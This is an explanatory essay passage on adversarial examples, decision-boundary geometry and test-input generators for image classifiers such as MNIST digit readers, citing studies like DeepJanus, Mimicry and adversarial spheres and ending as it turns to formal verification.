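One crossing in a million corresponds to a distance of about 0.48 from the boundary. The noise is much longer, with a typical length of *σ*√784, or 2.8. A tester could thus move the image by 2.8 in a million random directions and cross the boundary only once, although a move of 0.48 in the right direction would be enough. That shorter move could change every pixel by about 4 of its 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice.

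*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a flat boundary that 1% of noisy copies of an input cross when *σ* is 0.1. This boundary is 0.23 from the input in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise grows from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

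Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks that classify photographs. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then looked for the nearest error with a gradient-based search. Most distances were close to the prediction for a flat boundary, but individual pictures can deviate a lot. One in a thousand noisy copies of a panda photograph was classified as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for one found it at 0.189. A search for any error found one at 0.024.

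For boundaries of other shapes, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a limit. Let *μ* be the share of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, and suppose it is below one half. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

−*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and every other shape puts the errors at least as close. If one noisy copy in a million fails with *σ* = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.48 of an error, whatever the network.

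The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose the network is right within a distance of 3.14 from the original and wrong everywhere beyond that. About one noisy copy in a million then fails, and a typical copy is about 0.34 from an error, much closer than the original is. Conversely, a thin spike of wrong answers can reach almost to the original image and still contain fewer than one in a billion noisy copies. A low failure rate in noise therefore shows how far the original is from the boundary only if the boundary is roughly flat.

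### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

With real images, it is hard to tell how much of this closeness is due to geometry and how much to the data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, therefore introduces an invented task with an exact answer. Every input is a point in 500 dimensions, given as a list of 500 numbers. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to classify each point by its sphere. A short formula solves the task perfectly and serves as the test oracle for any altered point.

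Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then used gradients to move random points along the inner sphere towards a wrong answer, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart, so a typical point was much closer to an error than to any other test point.

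In a random two-dimensional slice through the space, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle halfway between the spheres, but in a slice through two directions that the search had found, the network misclassified the whole outer circle.

A simpler network shows how so many tests can miss the errors. It squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere:

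*α*₁*z*₁² + *α*₂*z*₂² + … + *α*₅₀₀*z*₅₀₀² = 1.

The *z*s are the coordinates of a point along the ellipsoid's axes, and training sets the *α*s. The network classifies a point as "inner" when the sum is below 1. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly only if every *α* is between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1.

Suppose the 500 coefficients *α* average 0.8, but one of them is 1.2. A typical point on the inner sphere has about 1/500 of its squared length along each axis, so its sum is close to 0.8 and the network classifies it correctly. Where the sphere meets the axis whose coefficient is 1.2, the sum is 1.2 and the network is wrong. Random points almost never lie near the end of any one axis, so random sampling will almost never find this error.

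After training on a million points, the network had most of its 500 coefficients outside the correct range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the count). Yet it made no errors on 20 million random points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at one in 100 billion or less. When trained on an unlimited supply of new points, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly. The faults were therefore avoidable, but random testing could not distinguish the two versions of the network.

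### A limit on the distance to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier of these spheres. If it gets a share *μ* of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*)/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of dimensions. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses the poles. Errors are farthest from most points when they form a single cap around a pole, but in 500 dimensions a cap with 1% of the surface starts only 0.10 above the equator.

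An error rate of one in a million raises the limit to only 0.21. To double the distance from 0.10, a developer would have to reduce the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The first network's result fits this pattern. It made no errors on ten million inner points, so its error rate could be as high as about three in 10 million. The limit at that rate is 0.22, and the measured distance was 0.18.

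MNIST behaves differently. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a possible set of errors that would contain 1% of the digits but lie far from the rest, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. For an ordinary digit classifier with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. Its errors are therefore much closer than its error rate requires, and something other than this theorem has to explain them. Mild noise is also useless as a test at a distance of 1.3, because if the boundary is flat, noise with *σ* = 0.1 crosses it about once in 10^38 tries.

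Later theorems replace the spheres with more general data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, a 2018 paper, considers images spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate its result. If a network assigns less than half of the cube to a digit, an image of that digit is either misclassified or within distance *ε* of a different answer, with a probability of at least

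1 − *U*e^(−π*ε*²)/(2π*ε*).

*U* is the highest density that the digit's images reach anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, *U* would be 1 and the probability at a distance of 1 would be above 99%. Real digits occupy only a tiny part of the cube, which makes *U* much larger. If they took up one part in 10^100, *U* would be at least 10^100, and the formula would guarantee nothing below a distance of about 8.5. A change that large can turn one digit into another, so the theorem does not explain errors at a distance of 1.3.

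*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves, conversely, that a classifier can resist small changes only if at least one class is packed into a small region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated how much the spread of real photographs limits robustness. They found that the spread of CIFAR-10 images would allow an imperfect classifier to withstand any change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel on more than 93% of images. They did not build such a classifier, and existing ones fall well short. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that this limit on robustness is lower if one assumes that networks mostly err on images that people also find hard to label.

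The number of dimensions still seems to matter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to several sizes and trained networks on each. At higher resolutions, the classes were concentrated in smaller parts of the input space, which should have made robust networks possible, yet adversarial examples became easier to make. They leave open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The design may be partly responsible, since *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that some networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data, also have adversarial examples.

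### How many dimensions do digits occupy?

Testers may not need to search all 784 dimensions. A person who writes a 1 can vary its slant, length, thickness and a few other things, but not each pixel separately. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane. In *d* dimensions the number grows by a factor of 2^*d*, so *d* can be estimated from the growth. Their estimates for MNIST ranged from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours they used.

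Another method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Given a slightly noisy digit, the model pushes the image straight back towards the real digits. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) counts the directions of these pushes. Real digits vary in the remaining directions, and this method gives far higher counts of them.

| Method | Images | Estimated dimensions |
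|---|---|---|
| Distances to neighbours | all digits | 7 to 13 |
| Compression with an autoencoder | all digits | 5 to 10 |
| Eight methods on the same images | digit 1 | 7.9 to 84.7 |
| Diffusion model | digit 1 | 66 |
| Diffusion model | digit 9 | 152 |

The autoencoder figures come from *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), which collects earlier estimates. The eight methods come from *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025). The diffusion figures come from *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), which also reports that neighbour-based methods severely underestimate the dimension.

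It is unclear which estimates are right. Pope and colleagues tested their method on artificial pictures with ten adjustable numbers and got about ten, but this is little evidence that it works at 66 or 152 dimensions. High estimates can also be wrong, since the method that gave 84.7 for the digit 1 in the survey gave 25.7 for a set of face pictures that most researchers believe has three dimensions. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as variation. Five numbers can describe a digit's shape fairly well, but reproducing every grey pixel at the edge of a stroke takes many more.

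The difference matters for testing because a grid with two values per axis has 1,024 points in 10 dimensions, about 7 × 10^19 in 66 and about 6 × 10^45 in 152. A coarse survey of the digits would therefore be feasible if the lowest estimates are right, but not if the highest are. In the sphere experiment, the search found no errors below 100 dimensions, although that does not prove there were none.

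A low intrinsic dimension makes learning easier. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds by varying 16 to 128 numbers, and networks needed more training pictures when more numbers varied. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference. This helps explain how a network can learn to read digits from 60,000 examples, even though a grid over all the pixels would need 10^236.

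### How flat is the boundary?

A tester does not need to map a simple surface point by point. If the boundary near an image is flat, for example, the point nearest the image and the boundary's orientation describe all of it in that neighbourhood.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured how the decision boundary bends near 1,000 photographs. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, which were largely the same for different photographs. In a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes is exactly flat while the pattern of active ReLUs stays the same, so the whole boundary consists of flat pieces joined at folds. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that its curvature is, strictly speaking, zero or undefined everywhere. Measured curvature describes how the boundary's direction changes from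 piece to piece over a short distance.

The few directions in which the boundary curves still matter. Some changes fool a network on many different images, and *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that a flat boundary does not fully explain why such changes can be so small. Two-dimensional pictures of the boundary can also mislead. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that the boundary looks far from the image in most random slices, while in other slices it is close and may be either flat or sharply curved.

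Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked at up to 50 dimensions at once. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on up to 50. They also tried random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, mostly over the first few. They conclude that the boundary is close to the image throughout large regions, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie in sharp spikes.

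This result also limits how flat the boundary can be. A direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to a flat boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong answer, could account for at most nine of the 50 directions, so the boundary must bend to account for the others. Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured, and they argue that earlier formulas for curvature contained errors. Training on adversarial examples made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images.

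The reported distances exclude mixtures that would have needed impossible pixel values to reach the boundary, which were up to 60% of mixtures for the ordinary network. The remaining mixtures may be closer to the boundary than average. The study also leaves ReLU networks to future work, and its 50 directions are a small part of the 3,072 input dimensions.

Near an image, the boundary is simple enough for a tester to find with gradients, which give a direction that random noise would match only by chance. But the tester can infer little from the result for one image about the boundary near another.

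### Boundaries away from natural images

If real digits occupy only a few dimensions, a tester might want to examine the boundary only there. Burfitt and colleagues recommend measuring near the training images or between classes, because most of the cube of possible inputs has nothing to do with the task. They estimated how much of a region lies close to the boundary by choosing random points in it and checking whether a small gradient step changed the network's answer. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the number of points, not the number of dimensions, so 10,000 points give the share to within about one percentage point. Among image networks of a suitable design, those with less boundary in the recommended regions tended to be more accurate.

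But the validity domain extends beyond the set of natural digits. If every pixel of a clear 5 becomes one or two levels brighter or darker at random, anyone can still read the image as a 5, even though a pen and scanner would not normally produce it. The digit reader therefore has to handle changes in all 784 dimensions, even if natural handwriting varies in only ten. Tests that use only natural digits cannot find errors in this surrounding layer, where the errors at an average distance of 1.3 may lie.

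Training on adversarial examples can make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a digit reader that Madry and colleagues trained this way. Its accuracy held up until the changes reached a size of about 4. By then, the search for adversarial examples was altering the strokes themselves, for example by removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, so people would also read the digit differently. According to the essay, such networks remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

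How much the more distant regions matter depends on where the inputs come from. A post office that scans envelopes will rarely meet an image that differs from a natural digit in a one-in-a-million random direction. The essay argues that these regions matter more when a person or another program searches for inputs that get a particular score. A network that is right on nearly all natural inputs can then be wrong on exactly the inputs that the search selects.

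## How do test generators search for the boundary, and what have they found?

Bisection is an easy way to find one point on a decision boundary. The tester starts with two images that the network classifies differently, such as a 5 and a 6, and averages them to get the midpoint of the line between them. The tester then keeps a half of the line whose ends are still classified differently, and repeats the process on that half.

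Twenty steps locate the crossing to within a millionth of the line's length. After eight steps, the two ends differ by less than one brightness level at every pixel, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store. If the blend gets a third answer, such as 8, the two ends of each half still have different answers, so the search can continue, but it may end at a boundary with 8.

Bisection needs two images. A tester who can compute gradients can estimate the distance to the boundary from a single image. Let *g* be the gap between the score of the network's answer and the score of a rival digit. The gradient ∇*g* lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel, and its length ‖∇*g*‖ is the fastest rate at which any small change to the image can close the gap. If the gap kept closing at that rate, it would reach zero at a distance of

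*g* / ‖∇*g*‖.

The tester calculates this for each of the nine rival digits and takes the smallest result.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of code paths shows when the estimate is right. It classifies an input as A when *y* is positive, and its decision boundaries are at 0.3 and 0.9.

| *x* | Gap *y* | Slope of *y* | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
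| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The estimate is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off between the input and the boundary. From an input of 0.65, it points down to 0.3 and misses the nearer boundary at 0.9, because the second neuron switches on at 0.7 and reverses the slope. Programs therefore usually take a step, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

Both methods can produce images that no one could draw with a pen. Halfway between a 5 and a 6, bisection produces the two digits superimposed at half brightness. The gradient method changes many pixels slightly. At a distance of 1.3, the average at which Gilmer and colleagues found errors on MNIST, a change spread evenly over the image amounts to about 12 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. A person can still read the 5, so the error is real, but it is weak evidence of how the network handles unusual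 handwriting. Where the boundary is much farther away, the changes needed to reach it can make the digit unreadable. Test generators try to reach the boundary while keeping the image a plausible digit.

### Approaching from both classes

DeepDIG, a generator by Karimi and colleagues, shortens the line before bisecting it. To explore the boundary between 1 and 2, it trains an autoencoder to rebuild images of a 1 so that the classifier reads them as a 2. For an image *x* and its rebuilt version *A*(*x*), the training minimises

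‖*x* − *A*(*x*)‖² + *α* × (the classifier's error on *A*(*x*) if the right answer were 2).

The first term keeps the rebuilt image close to the original, and the second pushes it across the boundary. Karimi and colleagues set *α* to 0.8. A second autoencoder then alters the rebuilt image until the classifier classifies it as a 1 again. This gives two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. DeepDIG bisects the line between them until the classifier's probabilities for 1 and 2 differ by less than 0.0001. It then repeats the procedure starting from images of a 2.

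They compared this with bisecting between random training images of the two classes, and with bisecting between each image and its nearest neighbour in the other class, where closeness was measured by neuron outputs late in the network. The table shows how often each method reached the boundary between the two classes, which were 1 and 2 for MNIST, and cars and birds for CIFAR-10. A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image.

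| Starting images | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 79.3% | 48.5% | 12.1% | 14.0% |
| Nearest pair | 86.5% | 22.5% | 13.6% | 38.5% |
| DeepDIG | 98.7% | 99.2% | 70.6% | 73.7% |

Their version of bisection fails when a blend falls into a third class, which happens less often on DeepDIG's short lines than on long ones. They also describe the simpler methods' blends as "sloppy" combinations of two images, but thought DeepDIG's digits looked real.

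If the team is right about the digits, the networks have a flaw. Their decision boundary between 1 and 2 runs through images that are plainly 1s, which they should classify clearly as 1. But nobody outside the team rated the images.

Karimi and colleagues also used their boundary images to measure how tangled the boundary is. They drew lines between pairs of boundary images and counted how often the network's answer changed from one point on the line to the next. It changed at 3.7% of the steps for the convolutional digit reader and 1.8% for the fully connected one. The convolutional network was still more accurate (98.75% against 97.57%), so a simpler boundary does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Of the boundaries between 0 and other digits, the boundary with 9 was the most tangled and the boundary with 5 was the least. A developer could use this ranking to decide which pairs of digits need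 more training examples.

### Moving the strokes

A program is more likely to produce plausible handwriting if it changes strokes instead of pixels. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a generator that does this. It converts an MNIST digit into a drawing made of smooth curves, each defined by a start point, an end point and two control points that set how it bends. It then moves one of these points a short distance, which changes the digit's shape but keeps its outline smooth, and turns the drawing back into a 28-by-28-pixel image.

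DeepJanus searches for pairs of nearly identical images, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it misclassifies. Each pair starts as two copies of a correctly classified digit, one of them slightly altered by moving a point. The program then repeatedly keeps the most promising pairs and moves another point in one image of each.

For each image in a pair, the program calculates *e*, the network's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit, so *e* is negative when the network is wrong. The program scores the pair by multiplying *e*₁ × *e*₂ and tries to make the score as small as possible. A pair with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.03, which makes it more promising than a pair with 0.9 and 0.8, which scores 0.72. If exactly one of the values is negative, the pair lies across the boundary and receives a fixed score of −1 instead.

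The other quantity rewards variety:

(distance to the most similar pair already saved) − 0.1 × (distance between the two images of the pair).

In early trials without the first term, the search covered only a tiny part of the boundary. The program saves a new boundary pair if it is more than 4 away from every saved pair, in the same units as before. If the new pair is closer than that to a saved one, the program keeps the pair whose two images are more similar. It also regularly replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones, preferably made from starting digits that have not yet led to the boundary. On MNIST, the search ran for 4,000 rounds with 100 pairs.

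Riccio and Tonella applied DeepJanus to two versions of the same network. They trained one with a suitable step size and the other with a step size a thousand times smaller, which left it much less accurate. They took 90 misclassified images from each network's boundary, nine for each digit, and asked people which digit they saw and how confident they were.

| | Accurate network | Weak network |
|---|---|---|
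| Accuracy on the MNIST test images | 99.11% | 84.34% |
| Read as the original digit | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Mean confidence for those images (−2 to 2) | 0.46 | 1.52 |
| Read as another digit | 21 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Mean confidence for those images (−2 to 2) | −0.10 | −0.88 |

The better network fails on harder digits. On the confidence scale, 0 meant "borderline", 1 "quite confident" and 2 "very confident". People were thus fairly sure about the digits that defeated the weak network but often hesitated over those that defeated the accurate one. In a second survey, two people each judged which of two images was easier to read, one from each network's boundary. They agreed on the weak network's image 77 times and on the accurate network's image 4 times, and disagreed 19 times. (These counts add up to 100, although the study describes only 90 such comparisons plus ten deliberately easy ones,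 so some of the 77 may be easy ones.)

But people still read 77% of the accurate network's failures as the original digit. Riccio and Tonella propose that a network passes the test if its boundary lies outside the validity domain, and this network fails despite an accuracy above 99%. The 77% is a share of the failures that DeepJanus deliberately searched for, so it is not the network's error rate. It means that bending the strokes of ordinary digits can produce many legible digits that the network gets wrong.

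The number of clear faults is less certain. Only one person read each image, and confidence varied widely among the 69, so some may be ambiguous digits that a second person would have read differently. The survey also had no "not a digit" option, so the 21 images that people read as something else could include both meaningless shapes and digits that had really changed, which the network may have read correctly.

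Riccio and Tonella also measured the average distance between misclassified images of 5s and a printed 5. The average was 10.60 for the accurate network and 10.33 for the weak one. This difference was consistent over ten runs but small, at under 3%. Much of each distance probably comes from the difference between handwriting and print. The legibility of the misclassified images is more informative for comparing networks.

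The same experiment was repeated on a simulated car that has to stay in its lane, with DeepJanus bending the road instead of a digit. Deciding which failures counted had taken a survey for digits, but roads could be checked against American guidelines, which set a minimum radius of 47 feet for curves at 15 miles per hour. Of the 142 boundary roads on which a well-trained network left its lane, one met the guidelines, with a radius of 47.4 feet. For a poorly trained network, 56 of 229 did.

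### Mixing two digits in a generative model

DeepJanus needs inputs that can be described by a few curves, and photographs of animals can't be described that way. Mimicry, a test generator by Weißl and colleagues, instead uses a generative model, which is a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. Their model, a StyleGAN, builds each image from a list of numbers divided into layers. The first layers mainly control the overall shape, the middle ones finer structure and texture, and the last ones colour.

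Mimicry starts with a generated image, such as a 5, and checks which digit the classifier considers second most likely. If that is 6, it generates a 6 and mixes the two lists layer by layer:

new layer = *κ* × (layer of the 5) + (1 − *κ*) × (layer of the 6).

Each layer has its own weight *κ*, so the result can take its shape mostly from one digit and its stroke thickness from the other. Because the mixing happens inside the generative model, the result is usually a single intermediate shape, not a double exposure. The program searches for weights that minimise

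|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two digits. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.11, and a tie gives 0. A further goal favours combinations of weights unlike earlier ones. If a third digit becomes the closer rival during the search, the program can switch to it. It needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and Sinvad. Like Mimicry, Sinvad uses a generative model, but it changes its list of numbers at random and keeps the changes that help. Each generator could call the classifier up to 15,000 times per boundary image, or up to 1.5 million times for ten images in each of ten classes. On MNIST, Mimicry took about 79 seconds per image, while the others took 3 to 4 seconds. On ImageNet, Mimicry took nearly seven minutes per image.

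Mimicry's images were generally closer to a tie between two classes, although on MNIST its advantage over Sinvad was not statistically significant. On ImageNet, 7% of Mimicry's images and 59% of Sinvad's missed the intended boundary, meaning that the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. On MNIST, this happened for at most 2% of each of the three generators' images.

About 20 people per dataset then looked at ten images from each generator and selected every class they recognised. An image counted as valid for a person if they recognised at least one class in it. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

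| Dataset | Valid: Mimicry | Valid: Sinvad | Valid: DeepJanus | Original class seen (Mimicry) | Rival class seen (Mimicry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 58.9% | not possible | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71.1% | 70.7% | not possible | 18.8% | 6.4% |

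On MNIST, people saw the original digit about as often as the rival. This could mean that the network's boundary runs close to the intended boundary, where people are undecided too. But the averages would be the same if half the images were clear 5s and half were clear 6s, and then the network would be undecided about digits that people recognize easily. A tester would have to look at the answers for each image to tell the two cases apart.

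The figures for DeepJanus on MNIST were 69.0% for the original digit and 9.0% for the rival. DeepJanus is therefore better suited to finding legible digits that a network misreads, and Mimicry to finding shapes between two digits.

Mimicry's validity rating on ImageNet is misleading. Raters chose one of the ten classes 71% of the time, but only about 25% of the time did they choose either of the two classes that the classifier scored almost equally. Sinvad did slightly better, at 31%, which Weißl and colleagues attribute to its tendency to only blur the original picture, leaving it recognisable. They consider generating clear boundary images for detailed photographs an unsolved problem.

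### Invalid tests and changed labels

A failure reported by a generator is valid only if the starting image's label is still the right answer for the new image. The label no longer applies if the new image shows nothing that belongs to the task or clearly shows a different class. If it shows a different class, the network's answer may be correct even though the test reports a failure.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured both. They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it a label from the task. They ran five generators on images of a 5 until each had produced 100 failures, and showed every image to two people. They excluded images if the two disagreed about validity. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels, and Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of a generative model.

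| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: valid images still a 5 | SVHN: valid | SVHN: valid images still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

All of Sinvad's MNIST images were recognisable digits, but 42% were no longer 5s. On house numbers, 91% of its valid images had changed into another digit. A developer who added the changed images to the training data with their original labels would train the network on wrong labels. DLFuzz had the best record on MNIST because it hardly changes the image, but this also means it tests resistance to noise rather than to unusual handwriting.

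People read DeepJanus's MNIST images as the original digit 93% of the time in this study, 77% for the accurate network in the 2020 experiment and 69% in the comparison with Mimicry. The studies used different classifiers and search budgets, and the 93% excludes images whose validity the raters disagreed about. Such a percentage therefore depends on the network and the survey as well as the generator.

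Checking by hand is slow, so researchers have proposed automatic filters. The two that Riccio and Tonella tested use an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and reject images that it rebuilds poorly. Neither checks whether an image still belongs to its original class. The filters agreed with human judgments 78% of the time overall, but only 11% and 16% of the time on DeepXplore's MNIST images. DeepXplore often turns the black background grey, which never happens in MNIST, so the filters rejected digits that people could read easily. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including some that looked to people like a meaningless patchwork.

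Better generative models do not remove the problem. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three types of model under the same search: a variational autoencoder (as in Sinvad), a GAN (as in StyleGAN) and a diffusion model. The search altered each generated image only until the classifier got it wrong, so most of the resulting images should lie just past the boundary. The table gives the results for a digit classifier with 99.46% accuracy, with the search using the larger of two step sizes.

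| Generative model | Reported failures | Valid digits | Still the intended digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| Total | 282 | 175 | 90 |

Only 90 of the 282 reported failures, or 32%, were confirmed errors. The diffusion model, the most advanced of the three, did worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it did poorly on greyscale images because it was first trained on colour pictures. It also took about a second per image, while the other two took less than a millisecond.

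The result was the opposite for photographs of pizza. The diffusion model produced 73 failures, all of them valid, and 63 of them still showed a pizza. This is probably because a few strokes separate a 5 from a 6, while a pizza can change a lot before it becomes something else. The diffusion model also received a text description naming the intended class, which may also have helped. Digits may therefore be unusually hard to alter without changing their label, even though they are easy to classify.

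### Generators since 2025

Recent work mostly aims for better control over the generative model. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) studies truncation during a search for boundary images. Truncation pulls the model's list of numbers towards its average, which usually makes images more typical but less varied. Testers want images to be both typical and varied, since an untypical image may be invalid and a typical one is less likely to expose a rare fault.

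*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) continues the work with diffusion models. *BOOD* (2025) uses a related technique to train a classifier to recognise inputs outside its task. It alters a picture's internal representation until the classifier's answer switches, then uses a diffusion model to generate pictures from the altered representation. The classifier is trained on these pictures as examples of unfamiliar input.

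*Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) addresses wrong labels without a generative model. Its tool draws a sphere of the same radius around each of many labelled images and tests random points on the surface. Where the spheres around a 5 and a 6 overlap, the tool reports no faults, because the right answer there is uncertain. The overlap serves as a proxy for the intended boundary. This makes the reports more trustworthy near labelled images of both digits, but not where the dataset contains only one of them. Because the test points are random, most of them will miss a nearby boundary in high dimensions, as random noise does.

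### The part of the boundary that remains unseen

A coverage tool for ordinary code can report that tests ran 80 of 100 lines because the total number of lines is known. None of these generators has a comparable total for the boundary. DeepJanus rewards pairs that differ from those already saved, but the number of saved pairs depends on the minimum distance the tester sets between them. A smaller distance gives a longer list without necessarily reaching a new region.

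Some measures do have a total, but it is the number of ways a network can confuse one class with another. Downing and Bultan count the pairs of right and wrong answers that the tests have produced, such as a 5 read as a 6. Ten digits give 90 pairs, and one image is enough to cover a pair. Weißl and colleagues measure how evenly the boundary images are spread over the rival classes. A tester can't tell from either measure whether the tests have reached most of the boundary between 5 and 6 or only one spot on it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) cites DeepBoundary, a coverage method based on a representation of the decision boundary. Someone would still need to show that the items it counts correspond to regions where a network's faults differ.

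Even if natural digits vary in only ten ways, the boundary among them has nine dimensions. Dividing each dimension in two gives 512 regions, and Mimicry's 100 images, which took up to 1.5 million calls to find, could fall in at most a fifth of them. If the higher estimates of the digits' dimension are right, even such a coarse survey would be infeasible.

A tester could run a generator twice and check whether the second run finds anything new. If it does not, the search may have covered the boundary, or it may be biased towards the same regions each time. Every generator also has shapes it cannot produce. DeepJanus draws strokes in nearly pure black and white, so it will not find faults with faint handwriting. Mimicry's generative model is trained on the same images as the classifier. If those images include no crossed 7s, the classifier has not been trained on them, and Mimicry is unlikely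 to produce one.

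## When can a proof replace testing?

Formal verification tries to prove that a network makes no errors near an image, which a test generator cannot do just by failing to find any. For a digit reader, the usual question is whether making each pixel of a given 5 brighter or darker by at most *ε* can change the network's answer. A program called a verifier searches for either a proof that it cannot or a counterexample, which is an altered image that gets a different answer. If the verifier finds neither within its time limit, it remains unknown whether a counterexample exists.

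With *ε* set to two brightness levels, each pixel can take up to five values, so the region contains up to 5^784 images, or about 10^548. A proof has to cover all of them without running the network on each.

### Too many cases, or too hard to decide

Researchers use "intractable" to mean either that a problem has too many cases to run or that it belongs to a class for which nobody has found, and probably nobody will find, a method that is fast on every instance.

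A problem can have far too many cases to run and still be easy. Suppose a digit reader has no hidden layer, so each score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The gap between the score for 5 and the score for a rival digit is then a weighted sum too, with weights *w*₁ to *w*₇₈₄. The worst image in the region moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction shrinks the gap. If the gap for the original image is *g*, the smallest gap in the region is therefore at least

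*g* − *ε*(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*₇₈₄|).

If this is positive for all nine other digits, the network classifies all 10^548 images as 5. This shortcut doesn't work for a network with ReLUs, because the effect of a pixel then depends on which neurons are active.

### Bounds and case splitting

Most verifiers begin by calculating the lowest and highest value that each neuron can reach in the region. We can do this by hand for the two-neuron network from the discussion of code paths, which computes h₁ = ReLU(*x* − 0.3), h₂ = ReLU(*x* − 0.7) and *y* = h₁ − 3h₂, and returns A when *y* is positive. Suppose a tester wants to prove that it returns A for every *x* from 0.6 to 0.85.

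| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.15 |
| *y*, calculated from these bounds | 0.3 − 3 × 0.15 = −0.15 | 0.55 − 3 × 0 = 0.55 |
| *y*, true range | 0.1 | 0.4 |

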